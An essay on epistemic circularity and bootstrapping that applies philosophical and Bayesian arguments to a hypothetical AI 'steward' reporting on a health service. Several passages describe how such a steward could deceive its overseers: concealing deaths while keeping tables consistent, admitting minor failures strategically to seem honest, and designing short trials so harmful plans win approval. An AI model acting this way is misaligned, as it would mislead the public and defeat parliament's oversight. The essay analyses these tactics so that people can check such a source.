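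The citizen in this example has nothing comparable, because the steward is her only source. If outside auditors had inspected its death records, she could be justified in thinking its figures correct without inferring this from the figures themselves. Without such a check, she lacks that justification, and if closure is true, she isn't justified in believing the published death rates either, as Barnett concludes. A defender of transmission failure could avoid this conclusion by giving up closure, but would then have to accept strange statements like the one about the death rate.

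### Whether ten correct figures show that the source is reliable

A reliabilist might accept the citizen's reasoning as far as her claim that the steward was right ten times, and object only when she generalises from it. Briesen defends a reply of this kind. Like Bondy, he thinks a reliabilist can reject bootstrapping as an unreliable process, because it supports bad gauges as readily as good ones.

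Vogel had already raised three objections to this reply. One is that any piece of reasoning belongs to many types, some reliable and some not, and there is no principled way to choose the type that matters. Briesen answers that reliabilists have this problem anyway. If a woman recognises a maple tree through her office window, we could describe her as identifying a familiar kind of tree by sight, which is reliable, or as identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is not. Reliabilists must find some way to choose the first description, and Briesen sees no reason why the same method couldn't work for Roxanne's case.

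Vogel also objected that reliabilists can't condemn circular reasoning because they need it to answer sceptics. Briesen replies that they don't need it against a sceptic who says our beliefs about the world are unjustified, because they can deny that a belief needs evidence to be justified. He concedes that they do need it against a sceptic who says we aren't justified in thinking our beliefs are justified, but he thinks answering the first sceptic is enough.

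Vogel's remaining objection was that each of Roxanne's steps is reliable, so it is unclear how the whole could be unreliable. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg answered this in 2010 with a rule he calls *No Feedback*. Roughly, people shouldn't use what they have inferred from their evidence to support a further conclusion that the evidence alone wouldn't support. Roxanne's evidence is a list of readings, such as "full, quarter, half", which gives her no reason to think that the gauge is reliable. It seems to do so only after she has inferred from it how much fuel was in the tank and then used those inferences in an argument about the gauge. Briesen explains that she breaks the rule when she generalises at the end.

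The citizen also breaks it. Her evidence is that the forecasts match the published outcomes, and she infers that the forecasts are true by assuming that the published outcomes are correct.

Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, think Weisberg bans too much. They argue that a complete ban on this type of reasoning is "both unwarranted and unwelcome", and that fairly modest restrictions, drawn from an older debate in the philosophy of science, are enough to block Roxanne's reasoning.

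A milder rule might let the public learn something from cross-checks within the steward's own figures. Deaths by region and deaths by age should each add up to the national total. Births, deaths and migration should account for the change in population. A careless steward would probably fail some of these checks, so passing them would be some evidence of care. But a steward that wanted to hide 9,000 deaths could take them out of every table, and the totals would still agree.

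Any diagnosis that blames only the generalisation has another problem. Titelbaum describes a version of Roxanne's case without any generalisation. Suppose she somehow knows that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. After one look at the dial, she believes that the tank is full, deduces that the reading is right this time, and concludes that the gauge is always right. This seems just as bad as her original reasoning.

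### Investigations that cannot go badly

Titelbaum's own proposal is about the investigation as a whole. He relies on an old idea that "some risk must attach to any reward", which he takes to mean that an investigation can support a claim only if it could also have undermined it. He calls an inquiry that breaks this rule a *no-lose investigation*. At the start, the person isn't justified in believing the claim, but she knows that she will be justified in believing it at the end if it is true, and that she won't be justified at the end in believing the claim is false. Titelbaum argues that, apart from a few special cases such as memory loss, any theory that allows no-lose investigations is false.

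His example is a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he is a seducer and convincing inventions if he isn't. The penalty for disobedience is death, so the king knows that he will hear convincing stories either way. The jester's stories all happen to be true. Titelbaum thinks it would be absurd to say that the king now has good reason to believe the rumour.

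A longer evening of stories would not give the king better evidence. Titelbaum adds that the king could have gone out and later asked an earl whether the jester had told plenty of stories. The earl's "yes" would be just as good evidence as hearing them all. Similarly, if a steward was always going to publish a favourable account of its honesty, a thousand pages of it would be no better evidence than one page.

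Titelbaum also shows that no-lose investigations are possible only if people can lack justification without being able to tell, at least if closure is true. Suppose a citizen investigates whether the steward's published death rates are reliable, her inquiry has all three features, and she can always tell when she lacks justification. If after ten years she still lacked justification for believing that the figures were reliable, she would notice. She knows that she would have it if they were reliable, so she could infer that they weren't. But she knew from the start that the inquiry would never give her a reason to think that. So she must end up justified in believing that the figures are reliable. She could work this out before reading the first report, and a person who knows that she will be justified in believing something is already justified in believing it. So she had justification from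 the start, and the inquiry wasn't a no-lose investigation.

Reliabilism permits these investigations because it makes Roxanne's justification depend on whether the gauge works, and she can't tell whether it does. Citizens would be in the same position if an honest and a dishonest steward published identical reports.

Titelbaum admits that he may not have explained everything that is wrong with bootstrapping. His ban on no-lose investigations leaves open which of Roxanne's steps to reject. A theory can satisfy it by denying closure or by adopting Wright's entitlements, among other ways, and these place her mistake at different steps. The ban is also easy to get around. The steward's forecasts could have missed, so the ten-year record is a no-lose investigation only of the claim that the published outcomes are true, not of the steward's forecasting. A steward that wanted to look testable could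 announce a small miss every few years without making it any easier to find out how many people had died.

### Reliability established in advance

In 2010 Cohen proposed a way to keep his principle without falling into scepticism. He argued that reasoning alone can justify people in believing that perception is reliable, before they look at anything.

Van Cleve explains the method with Cohen's example about dogs. Suppose that most pit bulls are dangerous. A particular dog is a pit bull, so it is probably dangerous. We can then drop the supposition and conclude that if most pit bulls are dangerous, that dog is dangerous. We are justified in believing this even if we know nothing about how dangerous pit bulls are. Similarly, suppose that a card looks red. Things that look red are normally red, so we infer that the card is red. Dropping the supposition, we conclude that if the card looks red,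 it is red. The reasoning didn't depend on which card it was, so it holds for all cards, and we can conclude that colour vision is reliable. Cohen therefore thinks that bootstrapping contains no mistake but gives people no new reason to trust their eyes.

Van Cleve objects that supposing one has an experience doesn't justify a belief the way having the experience does. Someone is justified in believing that a card is red because it looks red to her. If she only supposes that it looks red, she isn't having that experience, so nothing justifies her in concluding that the card is red. She could draw that conclusion if she already knew that things that look red are usually red, but that is what she was trying to establish.

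The method would be even less convincing for a steward. Someone would suppose that the steward reports a death rate of 9.1, infer that the rate is 9.1 because the steward's reports are normally true, and conclude that if the steward reports 9.1, the rate is 9.1. Anyone could reason this way before the engineers had switched the steward on, or about a crystal ball. Cohen offered the argument for perception, and it does not show that a particular piece of software can count deaths. If it worked for the steward, citizens would have been justified in trusting the figures before the first year, and the ten-year record would be unnecessary.

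### Accepting the circle

Van Cleve draws the opposite conclusion from the dilemma. According to Titelbaum, Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory that rules out bootstrapping will lead to scepticism. If so, people who think they know anything about the world may have to accept some circular justification.

Altschul objects that a responsible person in Reggie's position would realise that his procedure couldn't show that his perception was reliable, and would want other evidence, such as an optometrist's opinion. If avoiding scepticism means giving up intuitions as strong as these, he doesn't see why scepticism is any harder to accept.

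Whoever is right about perception, the public doesn't have to accept a steward's record as evidence of its own reliability. People who refuse can keep their knowledge of the world, though they will have no reliable death rate until somebody counts the deaths. The steward's report also differs from the sources that Van Cleve defends in his 2015 paper, which are experiences, such as seeing something or seeming to remember it. When a citizen reads the annual report, her experience justifies her in believing that 9.1 is printed on the page, but it doesn't follow that she is justified in believing that 9.1 people per 1,000 died.

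### How much depends on the right diagnosis

Whether the citizen's argument succeeds depends very little on this dispute. On most of these views, the ten matching years don't justify her in thinking the steward's figures reliable. The main exception would be a reliabilist who accepts bootstrapping for every source, and who would say she is justified if the steward is in fact reliable. But she can't tell from the record whether it is, so this view doesn't help her decide whether to keep the steward.

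The diagnosis matters more when people try to improve the evidence. Suppose parliament makes the steward forecast each month's deaths in each of 200 districts and then publish the outcomes. The steward could then be wrong 2,400 times a year, and a reader who knew only Titelbaum's view might think this largely solved the problem. On Barnett's view the problem would hardly change, because the outcomes would still come from an unverified source. Having volunteers count the dead in forty of the districts would satisfy both Titelbaum and Barnett, since the count could show that the steward was wrong and wouldn't rely on its word. It would also give the citizen the separate support for the steward's figures that she lacks according to those who believe in transmission failure.

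Even if the volunteers confirm every figure, her conclusion that the steward can be trusted does not follow. She has good evidence that it counts deaths correctly, and she can reasonably expect next year's total to be correct too. But the ten years of death rates contain no examples of the steward reporting truthfully on subjects that no volunteer can count, or treating people well when nobody is checking. Similarly, Roxanne could use a dipstick to confirm that her gauge is accurate without learning whether her brakes work.

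## When doubt about a source blocks its own evidence

Roxanne has no opinion at first about her fuel gauge. If a mechanic had warned her that the gauges in her model of car often stick at "full", she would have had a reason to doubt hers, and no number of "full" readings could have removed it. Some philosophers think that circular reasoning is harmful only when someone already has such a reason to doubt the source. If they are right, a public with no reason to doubt its steward could learn from the steward's own figures that the steward is reliable.

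### Defeaters

A *defeater* is a reason that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. Suppose a paramedic believes that a ward has twelve free beds because the steward's display shows twelve. If a nurse tells him that all twelve are occupied, he has a reason to think his belief is false. If a technician tells him that the display froze on Tuesday, he loses his reason for believing that twelve beds are free but learns nothing about how many are. Philosophers call the nurse's report a *rebutting* defeater and the technician's an *undercutting* defeater.

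An undercutting defeater can affect everything that comes from a source. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person comes to believe that his colour vision is unreliable, or considers whether it is reliable and can't decide. Either way, he loses his justification for all his beliefs about colours, and he can't get it back by looking at more coloured things.

The same happens when a steward comes under suspicion. Suppose a former engineer says that the steward leaves out some hospital deaths, and a citizen has good reason to take her seriously. The citizen is no longer justified in believing the published death toll. The steward then publishes an internal inquiry that found no missing deaths. The inquiry would answer the engineer if the citizen were justified in believing it, but the citizen's only reason to believe it is that the steward published it, and the engineer's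 claim has undercut that reason too. A second inquiry by the steward would fail in the same way.

An honest steward would have this problem even if the engineer had made the story up. It could still help clear its name by directing people to evidence they can examine themselves. For example, it could publish the names of everyone it recorded as dying in one town in June, so that the townspeople could check whether any deaths were missing from the list. If they found none missing, their knowledge, rather than the steward's word, should weaken the citizen's doubt.

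The scope of the suspicion also matters. If the engineer had said only that a software update in May broke the count of deaths, the citizen could still believe the April figures, and probably the steward's rainfall records as well.

### Bergmann's distinction

The philosopher Michael Bergmann uses this idea to defend some circular reasoning. He imagines a juror who doubts whether a witness, Hank, is trustworthy. A second juror reports overhearing Hank say that he is, and the first replies that this settles it. The exchange comes from Bergmann's 2006 book and appears in *Against epistemic circularity* (Bondy and Delaplante, 2011), which pairs a paper by Bondy with a reply by Kevin Delaplante and David Alexander.

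Bergmann agrees that the first juror reasons badly, but he blames the juror's doubt, not the circularity alone. On his view, epistemic circularity is *malignant* if the person is seriously questioning or doubting the source before forming the belief, or should be, and *benign* otherwise. Seriously questioning a source means withholding judgement about whether it is trustworthy, or believing that it isn't. Without "or should be", a gullible person could make her reasoning benign by ignoring obvious warnings.

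Bergmann argues that anyone who rejects scepticism, and who allows that some beliefs are justified without being inferred from others, is committed to accepting some circularity. Delaplante and Alexander give the example of memory, which most people trust because they remember it serving them well. According to *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), Bergmann concedes that circular beliefs can't answer a person's doubts about her own faculties. He replies that people don't have such doubts, so they rarely need circular beliefs to answer them.

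That is plausible for memory, but some people would almost certainly doubt a steward. By Bergmann's standard, they could not use the steward's record to settle their doubts.

Lynch and Silva question whether doubt always has this effect. A cautious scientist may run an excellent experiment and still withhold judgement about the result until someone else confirms it. Her work justifies the conclusion even though she doesn't believe it yet. So they don't see why a person who suspends belief about whether her senses are reliable must lose her justification for believing what she sees. The answer may depend on whether there is a reason for the doubt. The scientist is only being careful, but if she discovered that her instruments were broken, her experiment would no longer justify its conclusion. The engineer's claim about missing deaths is more like that discovery.

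### Justifying a conclusion and convincing a doubter

Alston conceded that a circular argument can't convince a doubter, even if it justifies its conclusion for other people. Goldman, in *An Epistemological Approach to Argumentation*, makes the general point that a speaker can't always pass his justification on to a hearer.

A citizen deciding what to believe may not care whether she could convince her neighbours, but a parliament deciding whether to renew the steward's powers has to care whether its members can convince each other. Suppose 120 of its 200 members trust the steward and 80 doubt it. Suppose too that the steward is reliable and that Alston is right, so the 120 are justified in trusting it because of its record. They can win the vote, but they can only tell the 80 that the steward's figures are accurate according to the steward. If the numbers were reversed, parliament would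 dismiss a reliable steward, and the members justified in trusting it would have no argument that could prevent this.

Lynch and Silva hold that we give someone a reason when we give her something she would recognise as a reason if she reasoned consistently from her own principles. This is a better standard than requiring an argument that every doubter accepts, which would let one stubborn member block any decision. A member who has always accepted counts of graves as evidence, but rejects one because it favours the steward, has been given a reason even if she denies it. The steward's annual report gives the 80 no such reason, because their principles don't commit them to believing a source they doubt.

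It is less clear whether the 120 should become less confident because the 80 disagree. The ancient sceptics held that people who can't resolve a disagreement should suspend belief, and that they therefore lack knowledge. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers who study knowledge today think a person can know something without being able to defend it to those who disagree.

In parliament, much would depend on why the 80 doubt the steward. If some had visited wards that the steward reported as half empty and found patients sleeping in the corridors, the 120 would have a defeater as soon as they heard about it. If the 80 simply disliked machines, the 120 would learn little about the steward from their disagreement. The 120 would have to listen to the 80 to find out which, so a debate would be worth having even if the result of the vote were certain.

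### Whether to trust by default

Now suppose nobody has any reason to suspect the steward. Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough to make it reasonable to believe its reports. Barnett calls the two sides *credulists* and *incredulists*. Credulists think it can be enough. Incredulists hold a version of Cohen's principle, so they think people first need a reason to believe the source is reliable.

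The best argument for credulism may be that people can check very little of what they know. A woman knows her date of birth because her parents told her and a certificate confirms it. She knows from books and maps that Lima is the capital of Peru, and she could check one book only against others. If she had to establish each source's reliability before believing it, she would know almost nothing about history, geography or her own infancy. Credulists conclude that she may believe what she hears unless she has a defeater. On this view, citizens may believe the published death rate of 9.1 per 1,000 if they have no reason to suspect the steward.

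Incredulists reply that believing something because a source reports it means treating the source as a guide to the truth. A person who does this without believing that the source is reliable has incoherent attitudes. Barnett adds that an unreliable source is fairly likely to be wrong about any given question. A citizen with no reason to think the steward reliable therefore can't rule out that it is unreliable and wrong about the death rate. If so, she isn't justified in believing the figure, even though nobody has accused the steward of anything.

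The incredulist has the stronger case when the source is a steward. He can explain much of our ordinary trust in other people without allowing trust by default. An adult who asks a stranger the way to the station has dealt with thousands of people and knows that strangers seldom lie about directions. That experience is evidence, even if she never thinks about it. Citizens would have no such experience with the first steward. Even if small children must trust their parents by default to learn anything, it doesn't follow that adults may do the same with a machine whose work they are supposed to be judging.

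### When to defer to an AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, takes a middle position on how people should treat an AI system that is more accurate than they are. He rejects *preemptionism*, the view that the user should replace her own reasons with the system's output rather than weigh one against the other.

A numerical example illustrates the argument for preemptionism. Suppose a doctor correctly judges whether a tumour is present in 70 out of 100 scans, the system is right in 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they will disagree about 34 scans, and the system will be right about 27 of these and the doctor about 7. If she always follows the system, she will get 90 scans right. If she overrules it in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, she will get only 80.

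But the doctor doesn't have to choose at random. She may know that a patient has an old scar that the system didn't take into account, and this could help her pick out some of the 7. Lange also objects that many AI systems return a result without giving reasons, so a user who discards her own reasons may have none left. He proposes that she treat the output as one reason among others, though a strong one. By default she should defer to the system, but she should withhold or reconsider her deference in any of the following cases:

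- The question is outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making mistakes.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- She has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

These exceptions would offer little protection if the steward were the only source on the health service. No comparable authority would exist to disagree with it. Evidence of repeated mistakes would be hard to find, because nobody else would have the right answers. Citizens who had learned most of what they knew about the service from the steward would have few independent reasons to doubt it. Citizens who relied on these exceptions alone would defer most readily on the subjects where they were least able to check the steward.

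Lange's account avoids this result by limiting default deference to systems that have demonstrated their reliability. He also requires continuing checks and some way for users to notice when they should stop deferring. He thinks few current systems easily meet these requirements, although some narrow medical-imaging tools come close. A steward that had replaced every other source would not meet them, however accurate it was. So in practice Lange agrees with the incredulist that people need evidence of a steward's reliability before deferring to it.

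Lange also argues that people can spot a bad human expert by signs such as incoherence or failure to follow a field's accepted methods, and that AI systems lack clear signs of this kind. He goes too far when he adds that they show no hesitation or accessible reasoning, because many systems now express doubt and write out their reasoning. But these signs would also come from the steward itself, and researchers have found that AI systems sometimes describe their own reasoning inaccurately.

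### What would count as a reason to doubt a steward

Even a credulist would stop trusting a steward if there were good reason to doubt it. One possible reason is that the steward has a stake in the public's verdict. Bondy notes that people become less trustworthy when they have something important at stake, as they often do in court. He sets this worry aside by changing Hank from a witness to a passer-by whom the juror asks for directions. A steward whose powers are up for renewal is more like the witness than the passer-by.

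Selection can bias a steward's reports even if the steward doesn't care whether it keeps its job. Suppose that every year engineers try out twenty versions of the steward and keep the one citizens rate most highly, and that citizens base their ratings on published waiting times. A version that understates waiting times will tend to win. After several years, this selection could have much the same effect as a motive to lie. Citizens would then have reason to doubt the waiting times but much less reason to doubt the rainfall figures, which don't affect the steward's ratings.

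The steward's ability to fabricate evidence is a weaker reason for doubt than it may seem. Most people could forge a letter, but that is no reason to think a particular letter is forged. The ability matters mainly because it weakens evidence in the steward's favour. In *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, Steup argues that it is dogmatic to think a witness reliable solely because he says so, but that it can be reasonable to judge him by thinking critically about a rich body of his testimony.

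This is plausible for a human witness, because a man who has made up his account of a whole afternoon will probably contradict himself if lawyers question him for three hours. A steward that wrote all the hospital records could keep them consistent for years, so its consistency would be much weaker evidence of honesty than Hank's.

An earlier false report is usually a stronger reason for doubt, but how much it should worry people depends on what went wrong. Suppose outside auditors find that the steward reported 310 infant deaths in a year when there were 370. If it had misread the forms from one hospital, citizens would have reason to doubt other figures taken from those forms. If it had recorded all 370 deaths and then published a lower number, they would have reason to doubt anything else it might want to hide.

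The steward might also find the mistake and announce it before any auditor does. This would be some evidence of candour. But citizens would learn that no one else had noticed a false figure for a year, and they would have only the steward's account of how it had happened.

### Ignorance without doubt

Bergmann's distinction works least well for people who don't know whether a source is reliable but don't doubt it either. The encyclopedia points out that Roxanne is in this position. She is merely ignorant about her gauge's reliability, and nobody, including her, doubts the gauge. If she also has no reason to doubt it, her reasoning counts as benign, and the distinction doesn't explain why she can't learn that the gauge is reliable by bootstrapping. It also doesn't explain why citizens who had never questioned the steward couldn't use its ten annual reports to learn in the same way that it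 is reliable.

Bondy takes the point further with a juror who has no doubts about Hank and no reason to have any. When this juror hears that another juror is unsure about Hank, he doesn't change his mind, but he begins to consider what reasons there are for thinking Hank reliable. Someone then mentions that Hank calls himself reliable. Bondy thinks this obviously gives the juror no more reason to trust Hank than he had before, although the circularity is benign by Bergmann's standard.

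Delaplante and Alexander are less sure. If Hank had said he was bad at giving directions, most people would trust his directions less. They suggest that, to be consistent, we should allow that his claim to be good at it might count slightly in his favour. They may be right, but slight support isn't enough to justify believing that Hank is reliable.

Bondy also appeals to a principle from the philosopher Stephen Wykstra. Roughly, evidence gives us a reason to believe a claim only when we could reasonably expect to notice a difference if the claim were false. A person with a bad cold learns nothing about whether the milk is fresh by smelling it, because she would smell nothing either way. Delaplante and Alexander object that this principle leads to scepticism. If a demon were deceiving our senses, everything would look just as it does now, so by this principle we have no reason to think there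 is no demon.

A defender of Bergmann could reply that the trusting juror should withhold judgement once he asks whether Hank is reliable and finds no evidence. His circularity would then be malignant, which seems right. But then the circular argument could help only people who have never asked whether the source is reliable, and they have no occasion to use it. Bondy notices a related puzzle. On Bergmann's view, a sceptic can't argue his way to a justified belief that his faculties are reliable, but he could gain one by reflecting less and no longer worrying.

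Suppose two sisters read the same ten reports, but only one asks herself whether the figures are accurate. If Bergmann's defender is right, the other sister is better placed to know that the steward is reliable, and a government could protect its citizens' knowledge by discouraging them from asking that question.

A less informed person can be justified in a belief when a better informed one isn't. A man who hasn't heard that his thermometer was recalled may be justified in believing its readings, while his neighbour, who saw the recall notice, is not. But the neighbour has learned something about the thermometer. The first sister has only noticed that she has no evidence of the steward's reliability, and her sister has none either.

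A steward could also be the reason nobody doubts it. Citizens might have heard of no false reports because there were none, or because only the steward's records showed them. Bergmann could say that citizens who know this should withhold judgement about the steward, even if they have never thought of doing so. The circularity would then be malignant for nearly everyone on any subject where the steward was the only source. This would be a sensible result for the steward, but the argument wouldn't apply to Roxanne, because her gauge doesn't control what she finds out about it. An incredulist can say of both Roxanne and the citizens that they aren't justified in believing their sources, whether or not they have ever questioned them, because they have no evidence that those sources are reliable.

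## How far a source's reports can change confidence in that source

Delaplante and Alexander suggested that Hank's claim to be reliable might count slightly in his favour. How much such a claim should count depends on how often reliable and unreliable sources would make it. Suppose Barnett's island has ten knights, ten knaves and ten fools, and Raymond meets one of them at random. All the knights and all the knaves would say they were knights, and so would about five of the fools. That makes about 25 people, ten of whom are knights, so hearing the claim should raise Raymond's confidence that he has met a knight from 33% to 40%. On an island with only knights and knaves, his confidence shouldn't rise at all.

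### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Raymond's calculation follows *Bayes' rule*, a theorem about how much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a claim. Her confidence before she gets the evidence is her *prior*. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

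new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A citizen who is 60% confident that her steward is honest has odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. If she gets evidence that is three times as probable from an honest steward as from a dishonest one, her odds triple to 4.5, or 82% confidence. If the evidence is equally probable from both, her odds stay the same.

In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Paul Milgrom (1981) calls evidence *neutral* if it should not change confidence in a claim. An account of quality controls is neutral if every steward, honest or not, would publish one. Milgrom also proves that whether one piece of news favours a claim more than another does, for every possible prior, depends only on the likelihoods, meaning how probable each piece of news is if the claim is true and if it is false. So a citizen who trusts the steward and a neighbour who doesn't should change their minds in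 the same direction when they read a report, as long as they agree about how often honest and dishonest stewards would issue it. If they disagree about that, the same report could reasonably push them further apart.

### A favourable report and an admission of failure

Suppose the steward publishes a report every year that either is favourable or admits a serious failure. Call a steward honest if it admits every serious failure, and dishonest if it hides failures when it can. An honest steward has a serious failure in one year out of five, so its report is favourable with probability 0.8. A dishonest steward publishes a favourable report with probability 0.99. The citizen's prior probability that her steward is honest is 0.6.

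It helps to imagine 1,000 countries with stewards like these, of which 600 are honest:

| | 600 honest stewards | 400 dishonest stewards |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable report | 480 | 396 |
| Admission of failure | 120 | 4 |

Of the 876 favourable reports, 480 come from honest stewards, so a citizen who reads one should lower her confidence that her steward is honest from 0.6 to about 0.55. Of the 124 admissions, 120 come from honest stewards, and reading one should raise her confidence to about 0.97. The admitted failure might make her think less of her health service, but she would have much better reason to believe what the steward published about the service.

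Bayes' rule requires these changes to balance on average. She has an 87.6% chance of reading a favourable report and a 12.4% chance of reading an admission, and her average confidence afterwards is still exactly 0.6. She therefore can't expect the reports to raise her confidence. If no report could lower it, none could raise it, which is the probabilistic counterpart of Titelbaum's ban on no-lose investigations.

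A long run of favourable reports lowers her confidence in the steward further. If each year is independent of the others, ten favourable reports in a row would reduce her confidence to about 0.15, because a dishonest steward would produce such a run about nine times in ten and an honest one about one time in ten. With nine favourable reports and one admission, her confidence would be about 0.82.

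The result depends heavily on the assumption that an honest steward would have a serious failure every five years. If an honest steward failed only once a century, it too would publish favourable reports with probability 0.99, and those reports should not change the citizen's confidence in the steward. She might estimate the failure rate from the history of health services run by people. But the steward could reply that it has made such failures extremely rare, and if she accepts this because the steward reports it, she is relying on its word again.

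### Strategic admissions

A dishonest steward that understood this arithmetic would start admitting failures. If it did so in one year out of five, as often as an honest steward does, both kinds of report would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the citizen's confidence would stay at 0.6 whichever she read.

The effect shrinks gradually as the dishonest steward gets better at imitating an honest one. If it admitted a failure in one year out of ten, an admission would raise her confidence to 0.75 instead of 0.97. If it admitted failures in two years out of five, more often than an honest steward would, an admission would lower her confidence to about 0.43, and a favourable report would raise it to 0.67. So a dishonest steward that cared only about seeming honest, and could admit failures without harming itself, would have a reason to admit them as often as an honest steward does. Citizens known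 to reward candour would therefore get less and less information from it.

But a steward often does risk something by admitting a failure. Suppose it has concealed 9,000 deaths, and parliament would probably remove it if this came out. A dishonest steward would have a strong reason not to admit it, so an admission would still be good evidence of honesty, at least from then on. The same steward could safely admit to sending appointment letters late. Citizens should therefore consider what a steward admits as well as how often, and give it little credit for admitting minor failures.

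Citizens should also give a steward little credit for admitting a failure that was about to become public anyway. If a newspaper is going to publish the concealed deaths on Friday, even a dishonest steward might admit them on Thursday. Citizens who don't know about the newspaper would take the admission as evidence of honesty.

### Contradictions and failed predictions

Information from a steward can also count against it. Suppose one of its tables gives 46,500 deaths in the north last year and another gives 44,000. A citizen can conclude that at least one figure is wrong without relying on the steward to be right about either, so her reasoning isn't epistemically circular. If both tables had given 46,500, she would still have had to trust the steward to conclude that 46,500 people had died.

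The contradiction is evidence that the steward is dishonest, but not proof, because honest stewards make mistakes too. Suppose an honest steward's annual tables contradict each other 2% of the time, and a dishonest steward's do so 12% of the time, because false figures are harder to keep consistent. If her prior confidence that the steward is honest is 0.6, a contradiction would lower it to 0.2, while a year without one would raise it only to about 0.63. The increase is small because she would expect consistent tables from either steward.

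Failed predictions can damage confidence in the steward in the same way, particularly when people can see the outcome directly. If the steward forecasts a winter without power cuts in the capital, and the power fails for three days in January, residents will know the forecast was wrong without needing a report. A correct forecast can be evidence of skill if it was risky, but a steward could choose to publish only forecasts it was nearly certain to get right.

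A steward's own output can often refute a claim about it more readily than confirm one. This depends on dishonest stewards making slips that honest ones don't, and a steward able to keep its false figures consistent would make none. Perfect consistency could even be a reason for suspicion. Records from 300 hospitals normally contain a few discrepancies, which an honest steward might leave in and a dishonest one might remove.

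### Many reports from one source

Agreement among many reports is stronger evidence when the sources are independent. Suppose five witnesses each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. One "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 divided by 0.2, which is 4. Five have a combined ratio of 4⁵, or 1,024, so a citizen who began at 50% should become 99.9% confident that the answer is yes. But if five ministries copy their answer from the steward, and the steward is right 80% of the time, the combined ratio is still 4. She should then be 80% confident, the same as after hearing from one ministry.

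Bovens and Hartmann argue in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* that coherent information raises our confidence when we get it from independent and partially reliable sources. Witnesses who haven't spoken to each other are unlikely to invent the same story.

Bovens and Hartmann's earlier paper, *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), shows that agreement among one source's reports is sometimes informative. It models a scientist who doesn't know whether her instrument is reliable. A reliable instrument always gives the correct answer, while an unreliable one gives a positive answer with a fixed probability, whatever the truth is.

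Suppose the instrument has a 50% chance of being reliable, the true answer has a 50% chance of being positive, and an unreliable instrument answers by flipping a fair coin. One positive answer leaves the scientist's confidence in the instrument at 0.5. If she repeats the question and gets a second positive answer, her confidence rises to 0.67. After ten positive answers it is above 0.99, because a random device would almost certainly have given at least one negative answer by then.

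This effect can be strong enough to make one instrument better than two. In one of Bovens and Hartmann's examples, each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive answer 20% of the time. Two positive answers from the same instrument raise the scientist's confidence in her hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.80, while one from each of two independent instruments raises it to 0.77. The single instrument's answers are better evidence that it is reliable, and in this case that matters more than the independence of the other two.

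This result makes ten years of agreement with a steward count for a lot only if an unreliable steward would report at random. A dishonest steward would be more likely to choose its story once and stick to it. If we replace the coin tosses in the first example with a single toss, whose result the instrument repeats every time, ten positive answers leave the scientist's confidence at 0.5, where it began. The philosopher François Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, identifies two limitations of the model. It treats unreliable sources as randomisers, and it compares a single source only with fully independent ones, while many real sources are partly independent.

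Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second favourable report can lower confidence in the claim it supports. Suppose a citizen is 50% confident that a new screening programme works. If it works, heart attacks and strokes each have an independent 50% chance of having fallen. If it doesn't, each chance is 10%. The steward has a 50% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable steward reports a fall 90% of the time whatever has happened.

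When the steward reports a fall in heart attacks, her confidence in the programme rises to 0.58 under Bovens and Hartmann's formula. When it then reports a fall in strokes, her confidence drops to 0.56. The two falls would be excellent evidence for the programme if she were sure they had happened, but even a good programme has only a one in four chance of producing both, whereas an unreliable steward would report both about four times in five. Her confidence in the steward therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after the first report and to 0.14 after the second. After eight more reports of similar improvements, her confidence in the programme would be back to about 0.5, because she would have almost stopped believing the steward.

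The basic model assumes that an instrument's reliability does not depend on whether the hypothesis is true. This assumption suits a thermometer better than a steward reporting on its own programme, since a steward whose programme has failed has more reason to report falsely. A citizen who took that into account should be even more cautious about the steward's good news.

### Choosing the test

A steward that never lies may still win approval for plans that would harm people if it designs the tests. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) illustrate this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to carry out but must report everything it finds. The judge knows that he chose it to get as many convictions as possible, yet she convicts more often than she would if she knew all the facts.

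The same numbers apply to a steward that wants parliament to approve its plans for the health service. Suppose 30 out of 100 plans would benefit patients and 70 would harm them. Nobody can tell which are which in advance, and parliament approves any plan that is at least 50% likely to be beneficial. The law requires every plan to be tested in a trial and the result to be published in full. The steward can't falsify the result, but it does design the trial.

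Without trials, parliament would reject every plan, because each has only a 30% chance of being beneficial. If the trials revealed everything, it would approve only the 30 beneficial plans. The steward can get more plans approved with a four-week trial. All 30 beneficial plans pass. Of the 70 harmful plans, 40 cause trouble within four weeks and fail, but the other 30 take longer to do damage, so they pass too. Half of the 60 plans that pass are beneficial, which just meets parliament's standard, so it approves all 60.

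Parliament has reasoned correctly. It knows how long the trials last and why the steward chose that length, and it rightly believes that a plan that passes has a 50% chance of being beneficial. (If parliament would reject a plan at exactly 50%, the steward could let one fewer harmful plan through.) But the trials have not made parliament's decisions more accurate. It decides correctly on 70 plans out of 100, approving 30 beneficial ones and rejecting 40 harmful ones, and it would also have been correct on 70 if it had held no trials and rejected every plan.

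Bayes' rule allows this because it restricts only the average of parliament's confidence after the trial, which must equal its confidence before. Parliament's confidence in a plan is 0.5 after a pass, which happens 60% of the time, and zero after a fail, which happens 40% of the time, so the average is the required 0.3. A failed trial leaves the steward no worse off, because parliament would have rejected the plan anyway. The steward can therefore let 40 of every 100 plans fail completely in order to raise confidence in the other 60 just enough for parliament to approve them.

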